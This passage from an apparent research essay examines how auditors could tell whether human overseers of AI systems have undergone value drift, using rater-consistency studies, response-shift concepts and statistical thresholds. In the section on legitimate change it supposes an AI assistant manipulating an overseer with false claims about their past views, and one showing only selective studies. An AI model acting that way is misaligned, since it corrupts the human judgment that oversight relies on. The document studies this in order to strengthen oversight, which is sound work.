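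A likely explanation is that people judge each case partly by comparison with others they have seen recently. Once the worst proposals are gone, an ambiguous one is among the worst that remain. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) cites a later study by Levari that supports this account. In that study, the effect shrank or disappeared when the rare category also came to include more extreme examples, which kept ambiguous cases at the same position in the range.

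Feedback can reverse the effect. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) reduced the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as before. When told after each answer whether it was correct, they called fewer of them blue. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, while those with feedback become more cautious because they notice that many of their mistakes are dots they wrongly called blue.

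Lyu and colleagues tested only colors and shapes. If moral judgments work the same way, overseers who never learn a "correct" answer would become stricter as a system improves. A developer who constantly checked overseers against an answer key could instead lead them to let more borderline actions through.

The next table shows what the first of these effects could do to an overseer who reviews 300 actions a week. In January, the AI system's actions divide equally into clearly bad, borderline and acceptable. By July, only 4% are clearly bad, and the rest are equally likely to be borderline or acceptable. The overseer always flags the clearly bad actions and never the acceptable ones. The rise from 40% to 60% in the last column is assumed for illustration.

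| | January | July, same standard | July, stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly bad actions | 100 | 12 | 12 |
| Borderline actions | 100 | 144 | 144 |
| Share of borderline actions flagged | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Total flagged | 140 | 70 | 98 |

The system takes 88% fewer clearly bad actions in July, but the stricter overseer flags only 30% fewer actions in total. The developer would underestimate the improvement and might train the system to avoid borderline actions that the same overseer would have accepted in January.

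In an audit, this seasonal change could easily look like value drift. If the audit contains 50 borderline cases, the overseer will flag about 20 in January and 30 in July. The extra flags are all a shift towards strictness, and random reversals would rarely produce such a one-sided change. Colleagues who review the same system would probably change in the same way.

A system that gets worse could have the opposite, more dangerous effect. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, people called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue. If overseers respond to misconduct in the same way, they will accept more borderline actions as the system misbehaves more often. An auditor would see overseers growing more lenient after months of exposure to bad conduct, and value drift might look the same.

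Albrecht and Spektor point out that it is still unclear whether these changes last once the mix of cases returns to normal. An auditor could test this by giving overseers a week of practice cases with January's mix and then repeating the audit. If their verdicts returned to what they were in January, the mix of cases would explain the change better than a lasting shift in their values would.

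## How consistent people are when they rate AI output

Overseers mostly judge what AI systems write and do, but only a few studies have asked people to label the same text twice. On difficult texts, people contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time, slightly more often than on the contested kidney cases. Most of the labelers were paid volunteers, and many of the texts did not come from AI systems.

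### Agreement with others and with oneself

Developers usually check raters by comparing them with one another, which measures inter-rater agreement. An audit for value drift needs intra-rater agreement, which is how often a person's labels match that same person's earlier labels. Inter-rater agreement can stay high despite drift, because two overseers who both became more lenient between January and July could agree with each other on both dates even though their July labels no longer matched their January ones. It can also be low without drift, since two overseers could disagree about swearing for years while each stayed consistent.

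*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) proposes using both measures to work out why labels vary. If raters agree with each other but not with their own earlier labels, the likely causes are systematic errors or a change of values across a population, such as the one that followed the #MeToo movement. However, experts' judgments of which texts were ambiguous, subjective or straightforward did not match what the two measures predicted. An auditor therefore can't rely on this method to diagnose a change of values.

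Both kinds of agreement can look better than they are, because people who label at random still agree some of the time. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives the example of 100 posts, of which one is hateful. If one rater finds it and another marks all 100 as harmless, they agree on 99% of the posts, even though the second rater may not have read any. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

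kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two raters in the example have a kappa of 0.

The table shows three ways an overseer could label 100 answers in January and again in July. In each case, the overseer reverses 20 labels.

| | Few answers harmful | About half harmful | About half harmful, one-sided change |
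|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful on both dates | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Acceptable on both dates | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| Harmful, then acceptable | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Acceptable, then harmful | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 68% | 50% | 48% |
| **Kappa** | **0.38** | **0.60** | **0.62** |

In the first column, the overseer calls 20% of the answers harmful on each date. By chance, the two labels would both be "harmful" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of answers and both "acceptable" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so they would match for 68% of answers.

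Kappa is highest in the last column, where every reversal is towards leniency. This is the most suspicious of the three patterns, and an auditor who looked only at kappa would miss it, so the counts in each direction matter more than kappa.

### The same texts two weeks later

Abercrombie and colleagues asked volunteers from Prolific to label 50 texts in each of four tasks, and again two weeks later. They chose texts that had divided earlier raters. Of the 30 people who started, 16 finished both rounds.

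| Task | Agreement with own earlier label | Agreement with another rater |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does a word refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% |

People reversed their answers 25.6% of the time on the question about offensive language, which is the closest to an overseer's work. An earlier hate speech study, also led by Abercrombie and with a similar gap between ratings, found almost the same rate. Average kappa for offensive language was 0.27 within individuals and only 0.05 between them.

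Much of the disagreement between these raters may have come from their own inconsistency. If they had all held the same view of each text and varied only by chance, they would have disagreed with one another as often as with themselves. On offensive language, they disagreed with one another 31.7% of the time, only 6 percentage points more than with themselves. Lasting differences of opinion seem to have mattered less here than in the most divided kidney case, where two people gave different answers far more often than one person changed their answer.

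The raters were also about equally inconsistent. Their self-agreement across all four tasks ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, and chance alone would produce about 3 points with 200 texts per person. An auditor might reasonably expect everyone to reverse labels like these at a similar rate, but that expectation would have been wrong in the kidney studies.

These rates would probably be lower for an ordinary mix of texts, most of which are easier to label. A longer gap between ratings could raise them. Abercrombie and colleagues cite a study in which people matched words between translated sentences, and people's agreement with their own earlier answers fell steadily as the gap grew from one week to a month.

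Evidence on longer gaps comes from one person. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "disruption" or "negotiation". The expert did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their labels, even though the expert had invented the labels. An overseer might similarly notice the same questionable step in an agent's work on two occasions but call it "deceptive" once and "careless" the other time. If so, auditors would get steadier results by asking overseers which step was worrying than by asking them to categorize it.

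### Preferences between AI answers

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of whether people repeat their choices between two AI answers. Developers often use such choices in training. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on personal facts about the participant. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices.

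Participants preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Some of the remaining choices were not full reversals, because participants could also say the answers were about the same.

With so few comparisons, the overall rate could be off by more than 10 points in either direction, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. But that difference does fit the kidney studies, where people were less consistent on cases they found close. The researchers used only the strong preferences to build and test their model of what people want.

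People may be more consistent when a question depends less on their values. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters used a five-point scale to score how similar two AI answers were. They later saw some pairs again with the answers in reverse order, and every second score was within one point of the first. This is a loose test, since two random scores would be within one point of each other 52% of the time, but random scores would not pass it every time.

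### Ratings of harm

Safety ratings also vary within one person. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning in different words. A person's two ratings of a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it. Nobody rated the same wording twice, so some of these differences might have appeared even without the rewording.

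A second dataset does contain exact repeats. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues describe 44 such repeats, but they chose only cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points. The examples therefore show that large reversals happen, but can't be used to estimate how often.

Raters with below-average consistency were also more lenient, rating requests about 13 points less harmful than the others did. Part of this link could come from the scale itself, because someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests.

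Whatever the cause, an auditor could mistake a change of staff for a change of values. If a developer dismisses its least consistent overseers between January and July, the group's average harm rating will probably rise even if nobody's standards change. The auditor should compare only people who took part on both dates. The study compared different people rather than following the same people over time, so it doesn't show that an overseer who becomes less consistent will also become more lenient.

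### Criteria drift

People who grade AI output often work out their standards as they go. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). In sessions of about an hour, they watched nine industry practitioners use software that turns a person's grades and written criteria into automatic checks. In the standard task, a language model had extracted names and other entities from 100 tweets, and the practitioners marked its outputs as good or bad.

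The practitioners' criteria changed in two ways. Some practitioners added a criterion when they saw a new kind of mistake, and some reinterpreted an existing one. For example, two of them at first rejected any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most entities were proper nouns. Another participant, who was unsure how the model should treat hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

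The practitioners judged proper nouns more leniently because they had learned more about the task and what the model could do. Their moral values hadn't changed, but in an audit this would look much like value drift, because the later labels would stay more lenient towards that fault.

The same process could be dangerous when the fault is more serious. An overseer might at first reject every answer that contains an invented fact, then later accept mostly true answers because the system rarely produces anything better. An auditor could not tell from the labels whether the overseer had realized that the first rule was too strict or had simply become used to the system's failures. Standards can also shift when bad cases become more or less common, so the auditor may have several explanations for the same change.

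Labels can also hide criteria drift. One practitioner twice gave an output a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad. An overseer who does this will look stable in an audit even after changing their mind.

Auditors can reduce the problem by letting raters' standards settle before the first measurement. One of Shankar's participants said everybody should look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. An audit could start with a longer set of practice cases in January, but new kinds of output might still change people's criteria by July.

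Developers can also misjudge their own progress when raters' standards change. Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI evaluator to match researchers' first ratings of research ideas, then used it to select new ideas. The researchers rated the new AI ideas 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but the apparent improvement disappeared after the team subtracted the change in each researcher's rating of a human idea that had stayed the same. The correction is uncertain because it depends on that one idea.

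### AI models as judges

Developers also use AI models to judge output, and overseers may consult these judges before deciding. The strongest models change their verdicts in 2 to 9% of repeats of essentially the same input, according to *Jagged Judges* (2026). Smaller models can be less consistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare closely matched answers 50 times, and 13.6% of their verdicts differed from the model's most common one. An overseer who always accepted an AI judge's verdict would reverse as often as the judge did. Consistent judges can still be biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found that one small model almost always repeated its verdicts but favored answers in one position about 69% of the time. Updates to a judge may cause more trouble than random reversals. Norman and colleagues note that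 providers sometimes change a model without announcing it. If an update made an AI judge more lenient between January and July, every overseer who relied on it could become more lenient too.

### The missing evidence on working overseers

No published study appears to have given working overseers the same cases months apart and reported how often they reversed their verdicts. Evidence is most lacking for people who approve an agent's actions, because the available studies cover labels and preferences for text.

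Researchers who label text seldom measure self-agreement. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported it, more than half of them about machine translation. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) point out in *Rating Roulette* that existing benchmarks contain no data on whether human raters agree with themselves.

Existing training data can't easily fill the gap. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that preference datasets do not always identify the rater, and usually leave out what that person had seen before, how long they had worked and whether they had taken breaks. They suspect that stressful conditions shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, but have not tested this. Most public evidence about strain in this kind of work comes from people who label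 unsafe content, with much less from people who rank AI answers.

In the hate-speech project, agreement between raters rose from about 69% to 93% over four rounds of labeling, so overseers with training and practice may also label more consistently than volunteers. But training between two audits would change people's labels.

Developers could measure this with little extra work by hiding old cases among new ones. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a figure of speech in research papers, used this method to check whether its raters' standards drifted. In each batch, every rater unknowingly labeled 40 early examples a second time. If an overseer's true reversal rate were 25%, 40 repeated cases would estimate it only to within about 13 percentage points. With 100 overseers, the group's average would be accurate to within about 2 points, which is enough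 to replace the figures borrowed from studies of volunteers.

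## When changed answers amount to changed values

An overseer's answers can change between January and July for four main reasons. They may vary at random, as most people's do on close cases. The overseer may use the rating scale differently, so that a 6 now means what a 5 used to mean. The overseer may have changed a moral view for reasons they endorse, which is reasoned revision. Or their values may have drifted. (Wording, season and the mix of cases also affect answers, but an auditor can control for most of that.)

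### Four overseers

Suppose four overseers judge the same 200 cases in January and again in July. For each case, they rate how bad an AI agent's action is from 0 to 10 and say whether they would block it.

| Overseer | What changed by July | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Reversed 25 verdicts, all on close cases, about half in each direction | Random variation |
| Ben | Rates almost every action one point worse, in the same order as before | New use of the scale, or greater strictness |
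| Carla | Gives more weight to the time an agent saves, but reversed only 11 verdicts | Value drift or reasoned revision |
| David | Blocks all 30 cases of fees hidden in small print, which he used to allow, after reading that most customers never see them | Reasoned revision |

Carla has the fewest reversals, with 11, but she needs more attention than that count alone would justify, because her priorities have changed and nobody yet knows why. David has the most reversals. They all go the same way and would probably last, so his answers look just like drift, but he can point to an argument that would justify the change.

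Ana is the simplest example. If she judged the 25 cases again in October, about half of her verdicts should return to what they were in January.

### A new use of the rating scale

Ben's ratings could have risen without any change in his views. Health researchers know this problem well because they often ask patients to rate their own health before and after treatment. They call it response shift. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, define it as a change in scores that a change in the thing being measured does not fully explain. They discuss three ways it can happen:

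- **Recalibration** is a change in a person's internal standard. Someone rates their back pain 5 out of 10, then has a kidney stone and learns what severe pain is like. They now rate the same back pain 3.
- **Reprioritization** is a change in how much different things matter. After a car crash that permanently limits movement, good relationships may matter more to someone's quality of life than physical abilities do.
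- **Reconceptualization** is a change in what a term means to the person. After a depressive illness, someone may count exhaustion as part of mental health rather than physical health.

All three can make health scores hard to compare over time. An auditor of values, though, is looking for reprioritization, so only the other two interfere with the measurement.

Recalibration can push scores in either direction. *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect* describes a trial of 155 patients in which recalibration made depression look worse after treatment than it would have by the patients' old standard, so the scores understated their improvement. The effect was larger after psychotherapy than after medication. A study of 1,025 adults also found signs that scores understated change, but in a study of 320 adolescents they overstated it. An auditor therefore can't assume that Ben's scale has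 shifted in a particular direction.

To find out whether Ben has recalibrated, the auditor could ask him questions that don't use the scale, such as which of two actions is worse. If his answers are the same as in January, his priorities have probably not changed, but he could still have become stricter about everything. The auditor could also ask how many hours of delay he would accept to prevent each action. An hour is the same length in January and July, so if he would now accept longer delays, more than his use of the scale has changed.

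Checking whether Ben blocks more actions is less conclusive, because people can also change what they mean by words like "unacceptable". In the experiment by Levari and colleagues, participants rejected more of the ambiguous research proposals even though they were giving verdicts rather than ratings.

Another approach is to ask people to rate their past selves. In 1979, Howard and colleagues studied a program meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although in interviews they said the program had helped. The researchers suspected that the program had changed participants' idea of what counts as dogmatic. They proposed a "then-test", in which people rate their present selves and, immediately afterwards, rate how they were before the program. Both ratings should use the new standard, so the difference between them should show the real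 change.

But the then-test depends on memory. Vanier and colleagues describe a theory that people infer what they used to be like from what they are like now and how much they expect to have changed. People who expect a course to improve a skill may remember having been worse at it, even if they learned nothing. An overseer who thinks moral views never change could make the opposite mistake and report in July that their standards were the same in January, even if they had changed.

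Changes in meaning and values can also happen together. *Response shifting*, a review of 14 studies that used interviews and other qualitative methods, found that reconceptualization commonly occurred alongside reprioritization. If an overseer now defines "deceptive" more narrowly, the auditor should check whether deception also matters less to them.

### Inferring weights from choices

Carla's change is easier to find in how she weighs facts than in how many verdicts she reverses. An auditor can estimate her weights with a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model, which the kidney researchers used for choices between two patients. For a decision to block or allow a single action, the model is:

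score = *c* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a fact about the action, each *w* is the weight Carla gives it, and *c* is her general readiness to block. As in that model, the chance that she blocks the action is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). The auditor enters her verdicts from one session, and a computer searches for the value of *c* and the weights that make those verdicts most likely. The auditor does the same for the other session and compares the results.

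Suppose Carla's *c* is 0. In January, she adds 4 if an action deceives someone, adds 4 if it permanently destroys data, and subtracts 1 for each hour of work it saves. By July, she subtracts 1.5 for each hour.

| Action | Cases in the audit | Chance of blocking in January | Chance of blocking in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceives someone and destroys data, saves 1 hour | 90 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Deceives someone, saves 4 hours | 20 | 50% | 12% |
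| Does no harm, saves 5 hours | 90 | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The new weight makes almost no difference to the 180 clear cases. On the 20 close ones, she reverses about 10 verdicts with or without the new weight, because she was undecided in January. With her old weights, about five of those reversals would go each way, but with the new weight about nine go towards allowing the action and one towards blocking it. Random reversals would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time.

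The fitted model can also separate some of the other explanations. If Ben has become stricter about everything, *c* will rise and the weights will stay the same. If Ana has become less consistent, all the numbers in her model will shrink towards zero, but their ratios will stay about the same. Carla's model shows a changed ratio, because it took four saved hours to make up for one deception in January and only 2.7 hours by July. David's model would show a changed ratio too, because hidden fees now count for more. We can use the model to detect a change in priorities, but not to tell whether the change is drift or reasoned revision.

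The auditor must ask for judgments the same way each time. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* found that people's ethical rankings of treatments depended on how they were asked. Numerical facts stood out more when people compared treatments side by side or adjusted one to match another, while other facts stood out more when people chose between treatments or rated them. If Carla made choices in January and gave ratings in July, the change in method alone could make her weights appear to change.

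### The noise floor of a fitted model

Models fitted to two sessions will differ even if the person has not changed. The judges that Boerstler and colleagues simulated show how large this difference can be, because they always followed one fixed rule. In Study Two, the judge chose the patient who had waited longer. If the waiting times were equal, the judge chose the one with more elderly dependents, then, if the patients were still tied, the one who would gain more years of life, then the less obese one, and then the one who would work more hours.

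The researchers used two methods to fit the models for each session. Logistic regression adds up weighted facts, as in Carla's example. Random forests combine many small decision trees and can capture more complicated rules. The table shows how often, on average, two models made the same prediction.

| Study and method | Different people | Same person, different sessions | Simulated judge, different sessions |
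|---|---|---|---|
| Study One, random forests | 75.2% | 80.9% | 88.3% |
| Study One, logistic regression | 79.9% | 84.8% | 90.3% |
| Study Two, random forests | 73.4% | 79.6% | 88.6% |
| Study Two, logistic regression | 77.7% | 82.7% | 89.3% |

Models fitted to two sessions with the same simulated judge disagreed on 10 to 12% of pairs, even though the judge could not change their mind. Each session had at most 60 choices, which is too few to determine the judge's rule exactly, so each model got some pairs wrong. Fitting error alone can therefore produce this much disagreement. An auditor who finds that Carla's January and July models agree on 88% of cases has no evidence of any change.

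The noise floor must be higher for real people than for simulated judges, because real people also waver on close cases. If each session's model is wrong about the person's rule on 6% of pairs, and the errors are independent, two models will disagree on 2 × 0.06 × 0.94, or about 11%, of pairs, as they did for the simulated judges. If wavering raised the error rate to 11.5%, they would disagree on about 20%, as they did for real people in Study Two. So each participant could have followed the same rule throughout if wavering roughly doubled the models' errors.

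A better control would be as inconsistent as the real person. An auditor could fit one model to all of Carla's sessions and use its probabilities to simulate sessions in which her weights never change. If her real sessions agree with each other less than the simulated ones do, her weights have probably changed.

People agreed with themselves only 5 or 6 percentage points more than with others, which surprised the researchers. But the comparison between people used models based on all of each person's sessions, while the comparison within a person used models based on one session each, so those models had more fitting noise. With the same amount of data in both, the difference would probably be larger.

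### How weights changed in the larger kidney project

Keswani and colleagues split their 404 participants at the median on how consistently they answered the repeated cases and, separately, on how well the models of their sessions agreed.

| | Session models agreed more | Session models agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| More consistent answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Less consistent answers | 55 people | 153 people |

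A median split puts half of the people in the lower category no matter how stable everyone is, so these numbers can't show how many people changed. The two scores were also strongly correlated (0.65). Noise would produce such a correlation, because someone who answers haphazardly gives the computer poor data and ends up with a different model each time. The 49 people in the top right are more like Carla, in that they answered the repeated cases consistently but their models differed from session to session, either because their weights changed or because of fitting noise.

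The researchers also measured how many facts people relied on, using entropy. If *p* is each fact's share of the total importance in a person's model, then:

entropy = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

Someone who relies equally on all eight facts about the patients has an entropy of 2.08. If one fact has 70% of the importance and three others have 10% each, the entropy is 0.94. Entropy fell over the sessions in both groups with consistent answers, with correlations of −0.23 and −0.19. It showed no clear trend among the 55 people and stayed high among the 153. Consistent people tended to simplify how they decided, even though nobody had tried to influence them. So if an auditor found that an overseer now ignored some facts, the auditor could not assume that working with AI was the cause.

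Keswani and colleagues found a correlation of −0.12 between the time separating two sessions and the agreement of the sessions' models, so time accounts for only 1 to 2% of the variation in agreement. But the sessions spanned two weeks at most, so a gap of six months could matter more.

### Why choices do not reveal reasons

Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow legitimate changes in people's moral views and ignore arbitrary ones, such as those caused by tiredness. But both kinds of change can produce the same choices, and so the same fitted weights. A tired participant might ignore a patient's drinking to save effort, while a thoughtful one might ignore it after deciding that it should not count. The researchers therefore want people to explain their choices too.

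Experiments can settle some of these questions without explanations. If tiredness is the cause, people should go back to using more facts in a short session after a rest. But a rest would not help an auditor decide whether Carla's new weight is drift or reasoned revision, because either would remain afterward.

Carla might give saved time more weight even though her values haven't changed. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) separates preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and values. If Carla's manager has started to reward quick approvals, the added weight may reflect a practical goal rather than a value.

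People's own accounts of their decisions are only partly reliable. Participants in the kidney study who completed all five sessions rated how much each fact had influenced them. Those with the most consistent answers were the least accurate in these ratings, because they reported relying on more facts than their choices reflected. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant, and it did not appear when the researchers compared rankings or written descriptions. But if people can misreport which facts they used, they can probably also be wrong about why their views changed.

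### Three possible signs of a legitimate change

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes genuine value change from change that comes from learning or reasoning. Learning gives people better-informed preferences, but a genuine change of values gives them preferences that are no more informed or rational than the old ones. Judging whether such a change is legitimate therefore requires some other standard. An auditor might check whether the change lasts, whether the person can give reasons for it, and whether they endorse it on reflection.

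Persistence helps to rule out moods and random variation, but illegitimate changes can last too. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked 140 people in Sweden to mark on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political statements. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them, two of which the tablet had secretly moved to the opposite side of the scale. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers as their own.

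A week later, 41% of the altered answers that people had accepted were still on the opposite side from their original view, compared with 12% of the answers the tablet had left alone. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because people were more likely to accept a false answer when they had been less confident of their real one. Among all altered answers, including those people had corrected, about 26% had changed sides after a week, which is still more than twice the rate for unaltered answers. The moral shifts that a persuasive chatbot caused in the experiment by Teng and colleagues also lasted.

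Someone who can give reasons for a changed answer may still have drifted without noticing, because people can quickly find reasons for views they never held. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate moral statements on a paper form, then to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. A hidden slip of paper had reversed the meaning of two statements, so someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now seemed to have agreed that it should be allowed to.

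69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants who had chosen an end of the scale still missed the reversal 31% of the time. Three independent raters judged each person's position from transcripts of the explanations. Their judgments matched the false answers at least as closely as the real ones (correlations of 0.71 and 0.59, respectively), so an auditor reading the explanations could not have told which views were real.

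Asking for reasons can also strengthen the effect of a false answer. Half of the participants in the tablet experiment had to explain their answers, and the others only confirmed them. A few minutes later, the false answers people accepted had shifted their views by about 17 points out of 100 if they only confirmed them and about 26 if they explained them, relative to the answers they corrected. Strandberg and colleagues repeated the experiment with 232 people and found the same pattern. An audit that required written reasons for every verdict might make some accidental changes permanent.

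Whether a person endorses a change on reflection is the test closest to the definition of drift, which depends on the reasons the person would endorse. Sharma and colleagues treat a lack of endorsement as a warning sign. They looked for regret or resentment in conversations with Claude, such as users who sent messages the assistant had written and later said "it wasn't me". They detected no cases in which a user had actually adopted a value judgment at odds with their own values. But they caution that such cases may still have occurred, because people may not notice the change or may never return to the conversation to complain.

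A deeper problem with relying on regret is that people reflect with the values they have now. If Carla has come to care more about saved time, she will probably approve of having changed, however it happened. Kanwal and Tran require reflective endorsement, but they also want changes in people's values to be coherent, well grounded in evidence and protected from manipulation.

Successful manipulation can pass all three tests. Suppose an AI assistant often tells an overseer, "You've always been practical about small omissions", although this was never true. The overseer comes to believe it, finds reasons for it, still believes it months later and is glad to be so practical. *Depolarizing American voters*, which reports similar experiments with false answers in the United States, suggests that people may infer their attitudes partly from what they seem to have said before, so a false record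 of their views can lead them to adopt those views.

Legitimate changes can also fail the tests. An overseer who has read hundreds of conversations with lonely users may rightly start objecting to flattery before they can explain why. They might change their view again a month later after hearing a better argument.

### Judging how the change happened

Another approach is to judge the process behind a change rather than the new view. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) treats preferences as suspect if people can't correctly explain them because they were unaware of what caused them. This rules out manipulation and induced addiction but allows learning and deliberate efforts to change one's own character. The people who accepted false answers would fail this test, since they didn't know anyone had changed their answers. David would pass if the argument he read really caused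 his change of view. Carla would pass if she gave saved time more weight because she had seen urgent repairs fail while they waited for approval. She would fail if she did so because thousands of agents' reports had emphasized the hours they saved, and she had never noticed their effect on her.

Carla might still be wrong about the cause, so the auditor would need records of what she had read and approved. The auditor could also ask her in January, before her work could change the answer, which kinds of influence she would accept. But she might rule out an experience that would have improved her judgment. Kanwal and Tran also argue that people partly construct their preferences as they make choices and answer questions. If they are right, Carla may have had no settled view on some close cases in January, and the first audit may have helped create one.

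David's change is easier to test because it depends on a factual claim. The auditor could show him good evidence that most customers do read the small print. If the argument caused his change, he should become more willing to allow the fees. If he keeps blocking them and gives a new reason, something else may have changed his mind. But even a change that responds to evidence can result from manipulation. An AI system might have shown David only the studies that supported one side, so the auditor also needs to know which studies it left out.

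## How large a change must be to exceed the noise

An auditor can use the standard deviation of the ratings and their retest correlation to calculate how far a rating would move by chance. This is simple for one rating but harder for an average, because errors in different ratings are often correlated.

### One rating

Suppose overseers rate how bad an action is from 1 to 7, the ratings of a case have a standard deviation (SD) of 2, and the retest correlation *r* is 0.70. (These values are assumptions for illustration.) The variance of a difference between two ratings is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, which is *r* × SD². So if nobody's values have changed:

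variance of a change = SD² + SD² − 2 × *r* × SD² = 2 × SD² × (1 − *r*)

standard deviation of a change = SD × √(2(1 − *r*)) = 2 × √0.6 = 1.55

If chance changes follow a bell curve around zero, 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of it. The minimum detectable change is therefore 1.96 × 1.55, or about 3.0 points, which is half the length of the scale. If an overseer rates a lie 6 in January and 4 in July, the difference is not good evidence of value drift. With a retest correlation of 0.90, the threshold would still be 1.8 points.

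Medical researchers calculate the same threshold in two steps, which *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires* (de Vet, Terwee and colleagues, 2006) explains. They first find the standard error of measurement, SD × √(1 − *r*), which is the typical error in one score and equals 1.1 points here. They then multiply it by √2, because a change involves two scores, and by 1.96.

The 1.96 cut-off is a convention, and *Significant individual change should be used as a lower bound* describes looser ones, such as 1.65, which random variation alone exceeds 10% of the time. An auditor might accept that rate of false alarms if a flagged overseer only has to take a second test.

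### Averages of many ratings

Errors partly cancel in an average. If the errors are all independent, the threshold for an average of *N* ratings is the threshold for one rating divided by √*N*. For one overseer who rates 30 cases, the threshold is 3.0 / √30 = 0.55 points. For 50 overseers who rate 30 cases each, it is 3.0 / √1,500 = 0.08 points.

Researchers who study patients find a similar gap between individuals and groups. *Measuring health-related quality of life in chronic headache* reports that one patient's score on a headache questionnaire had to improve by up to 21 points, depending on the topic, before measurement error became an unlikely explanation, while 5 points were enough for a group.

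But 0.08 points is far too optimistic for an audit. If an overseer is irritable in July, that affects all 30 ratings. A scandal in the news affects all 50 overseers. To include this, the auditor can divide the noise in a rating into three parts:

- shared: variation from date to date that affects everyone
- person: variation from date to date that affects all of one person's ratings
- error: variation that affects only one rating

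For *n* people who each rate the same *k* cases on two dates, the variance of the average change is:

2 × (shared + person/*n* + error/(*nk*))

The formula includes a 2 because the measurements at both dates are noisy. Adding cases reduces only the last term and adding people reduces the last two, but nothing in the formula reduces the first.

A shift shared by everyone doesn't affect the retest correlation, which compares people with one another, so the person and error variances must add up to SD² × (1 − *r*) = 1.2. Suppose the person variance is 0.10, the error variance is 1.10 and the shared variance is 0.02. Everyone's ratings would then typically shift together by 0.2 points between two dates. That is a tenth of a standard deviation, about as much as the largest plausible effect of disgust.

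With these values, the threshold for one overseer and 30 cases is:

1.96 × √(2 × (0.02 + 0.10 + 1.10/30)) = 1.10 points

This is twice the figure for independent errors. The person and error terms account for 87% of the variance, so an audit of one individual is limited mainly by that individual's own variation. Adding cases helps little, since the threshold is still 0.98 with 200 cases in one sitting. Spreading the cases over several days works better. If the overseer judged six cases a day for five days each time, and each day's mood were independent, the person term would fall to 0.02 and the threshold to 0.77.

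For 50 overseers and 30 cases, the threshold is 0.42 points, five times what it would be if errors were independent. The shared term accounts for 88% of the variance, so testing 1,000 overseers would lower the threshold only to 0.39. The 50 overseers provide as much information as seven independent ones, and adding more could never raise that to eight. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that correlation between raters also reduces the effective sample size of the preference data that developers train on. They add that a persistent shift in one direction biases the average even if raters are independent.

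Changes in wording also limit audits of groups. McDonald and colleagues found average framing effects of 0.22 to 0.50 standard deviations. At that size, rewording all the cases could move a group's average by 0.4 to 1.0 points, however many people are in the group. If an auditor rewords each case separately and the effects go in different directions, they partly cancel across many cases, but adding more people still doesn't reduce them.

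The shared term is the hardest to estimate because each date provides only one observation of it, however many people answer. An auditor can estimate the person and error terms from two sessions a few days apart, but needs many dates to estimate the shared term, or else a way to remove it.

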